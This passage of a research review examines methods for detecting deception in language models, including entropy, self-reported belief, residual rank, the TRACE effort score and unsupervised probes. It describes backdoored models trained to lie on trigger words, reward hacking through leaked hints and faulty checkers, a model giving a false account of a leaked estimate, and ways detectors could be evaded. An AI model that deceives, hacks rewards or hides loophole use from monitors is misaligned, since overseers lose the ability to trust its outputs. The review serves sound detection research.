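A competing prediction is that a well-practised lie may take little more work than the truth. In one common test, a cue such as the colour of the text tells people whether to answer a simple question truthfully or falsely. People who lie on half the questions are slower and make more mistakes when they lie than when they tell the truth. *Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) cites evidence that training reduces these differences, and *When deception becomes easy* also argues that the more recent experiments favour an effect of practice.

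Both predictions could also hold for language models. A model suddenly told to lie may have to work out the true answer and then replace it, while one that has produced thousands of false answers in training may go straight to the false one. If so, a complexity score would work best on the prompted lies that researchers can easily create. Cooney and colleagues' detectors did get worse when moved from prompted to trained lies, though they didn't measure effort.

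There is some evidence that a prompted lie involves extra steps. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) traced how a model produces instructed lies and found that part of the computation takes place at "dummy" tokens, which carry no content of their own. According to the paper's project page, these tokens draw on the subject of the question around layer 10, and the final token collects the result around layer 13. Blocking the link between the subject and the dummy tokens made the model much worse at lying, so the lie depends on this pathway. However, the experiment doesn't provide a score that a monitor could use.

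A typical language model performs the same number of operations for each token of a given text whether or not it is lying, so a monitor can't measure effort simply by timing the model. Effort has to be measured in other ways, for example by how uncertain the model is about the next token, how many layers it needs before its predicted word stops changing, how varied its activations are, or how much written reasoning it needs.

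### Entropy and late decisions

In *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024) tested the first two of these measures. They told models to complete unfinished statements, such as one about the capital of France, either truthfully or falsely. They kept only the statements that a model could complete both ways on request, which excluded those it completed falsely because it didn't know the truth.

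They then used the logit lens to examine the model's activations at the last token before the answer. This technique converts an intermediate layer's activations into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. For each layer ℓ, this gives a distribution p_ℓ with its own entropy.

To see how far the model still is from its final answer, one can compare p_ℓ with the distribution p_L at the last layer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

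D(p_ℓ ‖ p_L) = Σ p_ℓ log(p_ℓ / p_L).

Suppose a middle layer gives "Paris" and "Rome" a probability of 0.5 each, while the last layer gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Rome" 0.1. The divergence is about 0.74 bits. It is zero when a layer's distribution matches the final one, so if it stays high until late in the network, the model's prediction is still changing in the late layers.

*An information theoretic study of lying in LLMs*, a post by the same researchers, reports their main results for Zephyr 7B, a small chat model. When the model told the truth, its entropy was lower from the middle layers onwards, and its distribution approached the final one in earlier layers. The pattern was similar in two Llama chat models and under different wordings of the instruction. It was stronger on a set of statements about cities and much weaker on a set of trivia questions, where the models were less sure of the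 truth. The researchers used only descriptive statistics and call the analysis exploratory.

These results fit the idea that lying takes extra work, but there is a simpler explanation, which the post offers for the entropy result. A question usually has more wrong answers than right ones. A model that reliably names the capital of France can put nearly all its probability on "Paris", so its entropy is close to zero. If it must name a wrong city and splits its probability equally among eight, its entropy is 3 bits. An honest model would have the same entropy if a user asked it to name any European capital and it split its probability equally among eight. And a model trained to answer "Rome" every time could lie with an entropy close to zero.

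### The direction changes between models

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested three reasoning models: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. They used 100 ethical dilemmas from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench that put the model under conflicting pressures, and 334 questions from MASK, which tests whether models state what they believe. Each model answered under several system prompts. A neutral prompt asked for an answer, a "plain falsehood" prompt asked for a false answer stated plainly, and a "credible falsehood" prompt asked for a false answer that would appear honest.

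The table shows the change in mean entropy per token relative to the neutral prompt, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Benchmark | Instruction | Qwen | GPT-OSS | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThoughtCrime | Plain falsehood | −0.135 | +0.155 | +0.042 |
| ThoughtCrime | Credible falsehood | −0.055 | +0.226 | +0.073 |
| DeceptionBench | Plain falsehood | −0.452 | +0.146 | −0.008 |
| DeceptionBench | Credible falsehood | −0.003 | +0.140 | +0.006 |
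| MASK | Plain falsehood | +0.125 | +0.098 | +0.004 |
| MASK | Credible falsehood | +0.037 | +0.094 | +0.024 |

Entropy rose in GPT-OSS every time. In Qwen, it rose on MASK, but on DeceptionBench it fell sharply under the plain instruction and hardly changed under the credible one. The changes in GLM were small, and the one for plain falsehood on DeceptionBench was indistinguishable from zero.

Qwen's fall of 0.452 nats is the largest change in the table but perhaps not the most reliable. Asad and colleagues give ranges for the token-level effects in what they call "same-regime" comparisons, and these leave out some of the plain-falsehood results on DeceptionBench and MASK, so the models may have produced those answers under different settings. Qwen's figure for plain falsehood on MASK is also based on only 99 answers. This doubt doesn't apply to the ThoughtCrime results, where the plain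 instruction again lowered entropy in Qwen and raised it in GPT-OSS.

A detector that treats high entropy as evidence of deception would therefore have the wrong sign for Qwen on ThoughtCrime. Choosing the right sign for each model would require labelled examples of deception.

These figures also compare prompts rather than honest and deceptive answers. An instruction to answer falsely changes what the model has to write about, and the average covers its whole response, including the reasoning. Dombrowski and Corlouer measured entropy at the token before the answer, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But a monitor that averages over a long response may not detect the effect they found.

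A fairer test compares deceptive and honest answers to the same prompt. Asad and colleagues did this with a related quantity, the average probability that the model gave to each token it wrote:

C = (1/T) Σ p(y_t | y_{<t}, x),

where T is the number of tokens in the response y to the prompt x. Low values mean that the model often chose tokens it considered unlikely. For Qwen, low C distinguished deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of about 0.60 on both DeceptionBench and MASK. For GLM it was at chance on DeceptionBench, at 0.522, and reached 0.737 on MASK.

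### Asking the model how likely its answer is to be true

A model can give high probabilities to every token of a sentence that it represents as false. Asad and colleagues therefore also asked each model to make two judgements at the end of its response. *Belief* was how likely the answer was to be factually correct, and *commitment* was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged, whether or not it was true. The model chose one of ten categories for each judgement, and the researchers converted these to numbers between 0 and 1.

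When the prompt requested a falsehood, the models' average belief in their deceptive answers was only 0.05 to 0.12. Commitment was higher and easy to raise. When Asad and colleagues told Qwen to report the highest confidence it could justify, its average commitment to deceptive ThoughtCrime answers rose from 0.438 to 0.850, while belief fell slightly from 0.073 to 0.054.

The models also deceived in some scenarios where nobody had asked for a falsehood, which are the more useful cases for a monitor. Asad and colleagues call this emergent deception, and it occurred under both the neutral prompt and a prompt that asked for a correct answer in a persuasive style. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels after reading the question, the reasoning and the answer alongside the correct or expected response. It did not see the confidence reports. Its labels agreed fairly closely with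 human annotators' labels, with an F1 of 0.916 for deceptive responses. F1 combines the share of deceptive responses that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

The table gives the AUROC of each signal within these two conditions, with a dash where no figure is available.

| Model | Benchmark | Low belief | Low commitment | Low token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
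| Qwen | DeceptionBench | 0.884 | 0.732 | 0.603 |
| Qwen | MASK | 0.864 | 0.723 | 0.608 |
| GLM | DeceptionBench | 0.716 | 0.558 | 0.522 |
| GLM | MASK | 0.825 | 0.649 | 0.737 |
| GPT-OSS | DeceptionBench | 0.600 | 0.504 | 0.754 |
| GPT-OSS | MASK | 0.677 | 0.543 | – |

Low belief was the best of these signals for Qwen and GLM. The GPT-OSS figures are less certain because that model produced few deceptive answers, at most 33 for any result.

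Asad and colleagues also report AUROCs of up to 0.99 for induced deception. The highest, for GPT-OSS on ThoughtCrime, pools answers from all the prompts. On ThoughtCrime, the models were almost never deceptive under the two prompts that asked for correct answers, while GPT-OSS was nearly always deceptive under the three that asked for false ones. A score could therefore have a high AUROC just by reflecting which prompt the model had received. Qwen's figure of 0.884 is less affected by this problem and is the better guide to what a monitor might achieve.

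A model might report low belief only because its instructions had put it in the role of a liar. To check this, Asad and colleagues showed each answer to the same model in a new conversation, with the original question but without the system prompt. Among answers first produced under the neutral prompt, Qwen and GLM gave the deceptive ones an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 and the others 0.77 to 0.81. The models could therefore recognise many of their own misleading answers as doubtful even without the original system prompt.

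It is less clear whether models make this judgement while writing the answer. Asad and colleagues trained a probe on activations from models judging whether a response was deceptive. The probe distinguished deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. They then applied it to the models' activations while writing those responses. On pairs in which only one response was deceptive, the best versions of the probe scored 0.66 to 0.69, and random directions in activation space often did as well. A monitor may therefore have to prompt the model for the judgement instead of reading it from the activations that produced the response.

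A model with a reason to mislead its user may also have a reason to mislead a monitor that asks how confident it is. The instruction to report high confidence didn't test this properly, because it asked only for confidence that the model could justify. Low belief also doesn't separate a lie from an honest guess. A model that says "probably 1847" and rates its answer as 40% likely to be correct has told the user that it is unsure, but the score would treat its answer like a confidently stated lie with the same rating.

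### False answers that the model learned in training

Asad and colleagues ran a test relevant to the prediction about rehearsed lies, using models that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. In six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger, the model behaved as intended and reported its confidence often enough to study.

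These models gave their false answers an average belief of 0.45 to 0.87, far above the 0.05 to 0.12 for falsehoods that a prompt had requested. Low belief still separated false answers from correct ones in five of the six cases, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85. Low token probability often did better, at 0.70 to 0.98. In the sixth case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with the female-name trigger, every signal performed at chance. The model reported the same belief and commitment for false answers as for correct ones and assigned similar token probabilities to both.

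So training can remove the signs of doubt from a false answer, but it often leaves some behind. The sixth model may not have been lying, however. Asad and colleagues suggest that such models behave as though they believe the answers they were trained to give. If that is right, the answers are honest errors, and a lie detector should not flag them. Alternatively, the model may still represent the truth somewhere but have learned to answer by reflex, without using it. We can't tell which explanation is right from the model's reports or token probabilities. We would need independent evidence of what the model knows when the trigger is present.

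### Residual rank

Uncertainty scores depend on what a model might write, while *Rift* looks for conflict in the model's activations. The paper hypothesizes that a model that knows the truth but lies has to represent both the true and false answers, so its activations should contain more competing structure than those of a model that is merely wrong.

The score starts from a matrix H with one row for each token and one column for each coordinate of the activations at a given layer. Any such matrix is a sum of simple patterns. In each pattern, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure the strength of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. *Rift* defines the residual rank as the share of the total that remains after removing the k strongest:

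RR(H, k) = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / Σ σ_i.

It uses k = 8 and averages the result over all layers.

For example, if only the strongest pattern is kept (k = 1), singular values of 9 and 1 give a residual rank of 1 − 9/10 = 0.1, because one pattern accounts for almost all of the total. Singular values of 6 and 4 give 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, because the same total is divided more evenly between the two patterns.

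*Rift* first compared three conditions with small GPT-2 models. A "sleeper" model had learned to answer simple questions correctly (the honest condition) except after a trigger word, when it answered wrongly (the deceptive condition). The third condition was a separate "naive liar" that had learned only the wrong answers. It served as a control, because a measure that gives high scores to any wrong answer should also give them to the naive liar.

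| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Naive liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

The residual rank was more than twice as high in the deceptive condition as in the honest or naive liar conditions. *Rift* reports that the naive liar always scored between the honest and deceptive conditions, but in its figures for GPT-2 medium, the naive liar scored slightly below the honest condition.

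*Rift* then tested larger models without fine-tuning them. It used a role-play prompt in which a certain false answer was correct within a story and the model was instructed to stay in character. For each fact, it compared the residual rank of the model's false answer under this prompt with that of its answer to a plain question. The rank was higher for the false answer on all 18 facts with Qwen2.5-1.5B, all 40 with Qwen2.5-7B and all 34 with Phi-3-mini. With Phi-3-mini, the ranks for false answers did not overlap with those for plain answers.

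In another test, the model played a bluffing game in which it had to make the user believe a falsehood of its choice. In the control game, it helped a teammate. The false answers again scored higher every time, on 24 facts with Qwen2.5-7B and 11 with Phi-3-mini. Telling the model to make its lie sound natural did not lower the score.

*Rift* also applied the logit lens to successive upper layers and counted how many different words ranked first. The top word changed more often in deceptive runs, and in GPT-2 small this count separated them from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.92. This agrees with Dombrowski and Corlouer's finding that models settle on a prediction in later layers when they lie.

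### Whether *Rift* measures conflict or the prompt

These separations are too consistent to be luck. If lies and honest answers were equally likely to score higher, the chance of all 34 results going in the observed direction would be about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, the p-value *Rift* reports for Phi-3-mini. But a small p-value doesn't show what caused the difference. It could be the prompt, since every experiment used different prompts for lies and honest answers.

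Even the control for wrongness has this problem. Only the sleeper's deceptive prompts contained the trigger, at least as *Rift* describes them. The honest condition and the naive liar had nearly equal scores, and the deceptive sleeper scored about twice as high. Either conflict or the extra trigger word could explain this difference.

An extra word can change residual rank, which depends on the number of tokens. A matrix with eight rows or fewer has at most eight patterns, so its residual rank at k = 8 is zero. If every token contributed an equally strong pattern of its own, residual rank would be 1 − 8/12 ≈ 0.33 for 12 tokens and about 0.47 for 15. Real activations are far less varied, but the effect should be largest for short questions like those in the GPT-2 tests. Giving the naive liar the same trigger word, or training a model to answer correctly after the trigger, would show how much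 of the difference the extra word explains.

*Rift* tested the effect of prompt length with Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20 facts. It added repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until they were as long as the role-play prompts. The average honest score rose from 0.160 to 0.179, about a quarter of the way to the lies' score of 0.238. The lie still scored higher for all 20 facts.

The filler matches the length of the lie prompt but not the variety of its content. Twenty copies of the same word should produce similar activations and so add far fewer new patterns than twenty words about a story, a character and a false belief. A closer control would use a role-play prompt of the same length in which the character gives the correct answer. If the score for this prompt dropped to that of the plain question, conflict would become a much better explanation.

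The length test also left out Phi-3-mini, which had the clearest results. In a separate experiment with supervised probes, the same kind of filler distorted Phi-3-mini's activations so much that a probe from another model, which had worked well before, gave almost completely reversed results. *Rift* did not establish whether length had helped the original probe or the filler had made the comparison invalid.

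Scoring only the answer would remove much of the prompt's direct contribution, and *Rift* suggests a similar control for its probes. But with k = 8, any answer of eight tokens or fewer would score zero, so short factual answers would need a different k or a different score.

### From a pair to a single answer

*Rift* gets its "100% accuracy" by picking the answer with the higher residual rank in each pair, which assumes that one of the two is a lie. The experiment creates each pair with one prompt that asks for the truth and another that calls for a falsehood. A deployed model usually gives only one answer, and a builder who already had an honest answer for comparison could often find the lie by checking where the two disagreed.

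To classify a single answer, a monitor needs a threshold score. Each model would need its own, since the average score for honest answers in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.198, the same as the average for hallucinations in Phi-3-mini. Hallucinations are a greater problem because they can score higher than honest answers from the same model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, when *Rift* compared different questions instead of matched pairs, hallucinations averaged 0.208 and honest answers 0.176. *Rift* accepts that the score partly reflects uncertainty in that model. In Qwen2.5-7B, lies averaged 0.279 and hallucinations 0.227, and in Phi-3-mini the scores for lies and hallucinations did not overlap. *Rift* takes this as a sign that the problem shrinks as models become more capable, but three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, particularly since the lies had longer prompts.

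*Rift* is a single-author preprint by Petr Nyoma, who tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on a few dozen simple facts. Independent replication with matched prompts would support its claims more than another perfect score on similar pairs. Nyoma leaves open whether training could teach a model to keep its residual rank low while it lies.

### When too little reasoning is the warning sign

All the scores so far treat extra doubt or structure as suspicious. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) looks for the reverse in reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward through a loophole instead of by doing the task. A model that has found the answer hidden in a question doesn't need to solve the problem, but it may still write a plausible solution. Its reasoning then gives a false account of where the answer came from, as Mythos Preview's submission did with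 the leaked estimate. Wang and colleagues test whether the model used the loophole, not whether it intended to mislead.

TRACE measures how much of its written reasoning a model needs to reach its answer. The length of the reasoning is a poor guide to this, because a model can write a long justification for an answer it already has. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points and forces the model to answer immediately. For maths problems, it samples five answers at each point and records the share that earn the reward. The score is the area under the curve of expected reward against the fraction of the reasoning kept.

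Suppose we cut the reasoning at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its length. A model that solves the problem might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.275. A model that copies a hidden answer might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an area of 0.975, and this higher score means less effort.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models on maths and programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one maths setting, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the program that checked the answers accepted any negative number, so models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. To label responses for the evaluation, Wang and colleagues replaced the hint with a wrong one or removed the fault from the checker. If the model then failed,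 they counted the original response as hacking.

TRACE itself doesn't use those labels. Its threshold is the average score of the model before this training. That original model serves as a trusted set, on the assumption that it wasn't exploiting loopholes.

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with larger language models that read the written reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model had learned to use hints and then received problems both with and without them. On maths, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 and the larger model about 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. F1 depends on how common cheating is in the test. If half the responses involved cheating, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, so TRACE's programming result is weak, although much better than the larger model's.

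The two approaches tend to catch different hacks. When Wang and colleagues replaced a hint such as "12" with "3 × 3 + 3", the model took longer to learn to exploit the hint. Harder hints were also more likely to appear in its reasoning, where a reader could catch them. Simple hints left little trace in the reasoning, but they should let the model answer earliest.

TRACE scores also helped to identify a loophole without a prior description of it. Wang and colleagues trained a model on data in which about a quarter of the problems contained hints, then divided its responses into two clusters by score. A language model compared the clusters and correctly identified the problem IDs as the loophole. It did not identify the loophole when they grouped the responses by the reader's verdicts instead.

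### What low effort leaves undecided

An easy problem produces the same curve as an answer obtained through a loophole, because a model that can solve the problem at once doesn't need the written reasoning either. Wang and colleagues recognise several ways this confusion can arise. On multiple-choice questions, a model may guess early from the options. Training can also teach a model to keep writing after it has found the answer, which raises its score on honest work. They suggest correcting for that increase by measuring it on problems known to have no loophole, but they did not test the correction.

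The threshold depends on a similar assumption. The original model mostly solves the easiest problems, so its average score should be higher than the scores of a trained model that honestly solves harder ones. On the easy problems, though, an honest model whose habits hadn't changed would exceed its old average quite often. If the original model was already using some of the hints, the threshold would be too high and TRACE would miss more hacks.

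TRACE also needs a reward that it can calculate for every early answer, which is simple for a maths problem with a checker but not for a letter or a business plan, and it must have written reasoning to cut short. One small model learned to exploit a programming loophole without writing any reasoning, so neither TRACE nor the reader could assess it.

Both high and low effort can indicate deception, because deception can make one part of a task harder and another part easier. In the database case, finding the number took Mythos Preview less work than an honest estimate would have, because it already had the answer. Choosing an interval that looked natural took extra reasoning about appearances. A single score for the whole response could look ordinary if the saving and the extra work offset each other. Anyone building a detector has to decide which step deception should make harder or easier,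 and compare that step with the same step in an honest attempt at the task.

Wang and colleagues expect that using TRACE during training to penalise responses that show too little effort would backfire. The model could learn to reveal the loophole's answer only after writing all its reasoning. Early answers would then fail, and the response would score like an honest one.

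## Ruling out difficulty, wording and changes in the data

In most experiments, the lies differ from the honest answers in more than honesty. They may follow longer prompts, answer harder questions or have a different tone. Labelled examples can help a probe separate honesty from these other differences, but a method without labels tends to detect whichever difference is largest.

### Contrast-consistent search

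The clearest evidence of this tendency comes from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS is designed to answer yes-or-no questions from a model's activations without using any labelled answers. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method writes out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻), and records the activations for both. These differ partly because the texts end in different words, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. A linear probe then gives each version a probability p of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

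L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

averaged over all questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids commitment by giving both versions 0.5. For "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" give a loss of 0 + 0.01, while 0.5 for each gives 0 + 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This made CCS look promising for detecting when a model's output contradicts what it internally represents as true.

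But the loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also describe a way to choose that, in principle, needs no labels.

### Why the loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that many features other than truth satisfy the same loss. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss on every question is

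[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0.

No probe can do better, yet this one answers "Yes" to every question about animals and "No" to all the others.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem starts from a trained probe and any set of answers. Wherever the probe disagrees with those answers, they replace both of its probabilities p with 1 − p. The new probe gives the chosen answers and has exactly the same loss, provided the loss treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. The original loss doesn't quite do this, so they corrected it first.

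These proofs don't show that training would find such a probe, or that it could be linear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which were trained identically except for their random starting points, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. PCA and k-means clustering also separated the prompts by the added word instead of by sentiment.

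Real datasets don't contain such a convenient pair of words, so another experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice. She is unrelated to the Alice in EleutherAI's quirky models. Each prompt said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted her opinion with high accuracy but did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. They may not have represented her opinion as such, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could get the same result by checking whether her word matched the word at the end of the prompt.

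In a subtler version, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion on the question being asked, but its earlier examples showed that she always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave the answer Alice would have given, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct one.

Ordinary prompt changes also affected accuracy. On questions about common misconceptions, an instruction to interpret everything literally improved it, especially for PCA and k-means. Someone working without labels would have had no way to know which prompt was better.

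The consistency requirement may also matter less than the theory suggests. An analysis of the original CCS results found that PCA, which ignores the requirement, was about 97–98% as effective. Adding more requirements might not help either. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many different people, since this helps in predicting text, and each person's beliefs can be as logically consistent as the model's own.

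### Repairs to unsupervised methods

CCS removes the most obvious difference, between "Yes" and "No", and relies on the next most obvious one being truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes also removing other differences by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews form two clusters, the difference between them should largely disappear.

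The most recent broad test suggests that the problem remains. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared CCS, PCA, prompting methods and combinations of these on Llama models. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of political claims, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts, even when the prompt asked about the facts. The researchers also ran limited trials of cluster normalisation, which didn't change their conclusions.

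Canavan and colleagues also varied how many of the unlabelled training examples were correct. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the examples were correct, which is close to what a developer with almost entirely honest data would face. In another test, the methods had to pick out malicious computer commands after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. Only a probe trained on an easier labelled task exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger Llama model.

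The same weakness affects anomaly scores that use an unlabelled batch, such as quantum entropy. If half the examples in the batch ended in "Banana" and half in "Shed", that difference could easily affect the scores more than a few lies would. A Mahalanobis score fitted only to trusted data doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, but it still rises for any unfamiliar wording. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use unsupervised methods mainly where they have no labels to check them against.

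### Detectors of honest error

Researchers use very similar scores to find hallucinations and other factual errors. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, started from a trusted set of true statements, such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya". They compared each coordinate of a new sentence's activation with the same coordinate in the trusted set, and turned its rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. If nothing is unusual, about 5% of the p-values should fall below 0.05. Their method searches for the group of sentences and coordinates in which the number of low p-values differs most from this expectation, using the statistic

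|N_α − αN| / √(Nα(1 − α)),

where N is the number of p-values in the group and N_α is the number below α. If 90 out of 1,000 p-values fell below 0.05, where 50 would be normal, the statistic would be 40/6.9 ≈ 5.8.

The test sets contained 800 statements about cities, 10% of them false. On layer 20 of OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, one version of the scan found 60.5% of the false statements, and 45% of the sentences it flagged were false. A classifier trained on labelled statements about other topics found 74.2%, but 33% of the sentences it flagged were false. On BERT, an older and smaller model, both methods performed close to chance.

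The models in this test only read the false statements. But a label-free deception detector works almost the same way, so a developer who ran this scan on a model's answers couldn't tell from the score whether a flagged answer was a lie or a mistake.

Uncertainty scores have the same ambiguity. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy over the groups. Ten differently worded answers that all name Paris have an entropy of zero. If five name Paris, three Lyon and two Nice, the entropy is about 1.49 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. Kossen and colleagues later trained probes to predict this entropy from the activations behind a single answer, so that scoring an answer doesn't require repeated sampling.

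As with next-token entropy, a lying model can have high semantic entropy if its false answers vary, or zero if it always tells the same lie. High semantic entropy can therefore accompany a lie or an honest guess, and low semantic entropy can accompany a lie or a consistent misconception.

### Probes that respond to the instruction to lie

Labelled examples don't remove these problems if the labels always coincide with something else. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset contained 1,000 factual questions, each answered once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to answer falsely. The probes read the activation at the last token of the answer and separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

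The models often failed to lie, though. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers still contained the correct one. Kumar scored these separately from the answers that left it out:

| Model | Told to lie, correct answer absent | Told to lie, correct answer present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

So the probes did equally well whether or not the model had lied. The check for lying was crude because it only searched for the expected text. For example, it counted an answer that mentioned "World War II" as a lie because the expected text was "WWII". But if the probes were responding to falsehood, even a rough split between lies and truthful answers should have produced some difference.

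Kumar suggests that the probes may have detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, or only the instruction to lie in the prompt. He thinks the identical scores make the second explanation more likely but don't rule out the first. Probes on all four models also reached an AUROC above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, which may reflect the system prompt, so Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing where to place the probes. The wording of the answers revealed little, since a classifier that saw only the text scored between about 0.48 and 0.56.

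*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also found that the prompt mattered most, with the choice of system prompt explaining 70.6% of the variation in probe performance and the training data 2.5%. The paper interprets this as a sign that such probes learn to recognise intent, but Kumar's comparison shows why they might instead be recognising the prompt itself. A probe that recognised only the instruction would miss lies that nobody requested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives reason to worry about this, because at the chosen threshold its detector caught only 9% of spontaneous lies in the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

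### Changing the kind of deception

Kumar also tested each probe on kinds of deception it hadn't been trained on. The three kinds were instructed lies, role-play in which a character had to deceive, and answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Every AUROC was above 0.98 when the training and test data were of the same kind. The table shows the results when they were of different kinds.

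| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies | Contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
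| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Only the probes trained on role-play transferred reasonably well, and even they failed in some models. Moving the probes to the best layer for the new data and retraining them there did not help. The size of the move's effect is uncertain because the averages given for before the move, 0.711 for the 12B model and 0.602 for the 27B model, do not match the table, where the corresponding figures average 0.575 and 0.418.

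Kumar concludes that no single direction in activation space represents deception. The transfer results support this, but his result for the direction in which the activations varied most does not. That direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80 for instructed lies. A linear probe, which also scores activations along a single direction, was almost perfect on the same data, so a good direction for instructed lies did exist. A method that kept only the largest source of variation would have lost much of the signal, even though half the examples were supposed lies.

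The scores far below 0.5 in the table don't mean that the model had stopped representing the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model sees a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be tracking either, and more data of this kind wouldn't show which. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the truth must have an AUROC of 1 − a for the answer the game calls for.

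In a Gemma model trained to play this game, the ally-only probe scored 0.006 for the truth on rivals, and a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a copy of the secret bit, which the prompt stated openly. But the truth could clearly still be recovered from the model. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains other researchers' failures. A builder with a trusted set can't use a model's honest behaviour on cooperative tasks to tell whether a detector tracks what the model believes or what the task calls for.

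### Changing the style

In another test, Kumar kept the instructions to be honest or to lie but added a style, such as that of a pirate, a small child or an academic. The probes trained without these styles did much worse. Across eight styles, the average AUROC was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which changes their activations more.

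He then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the earlier failure.

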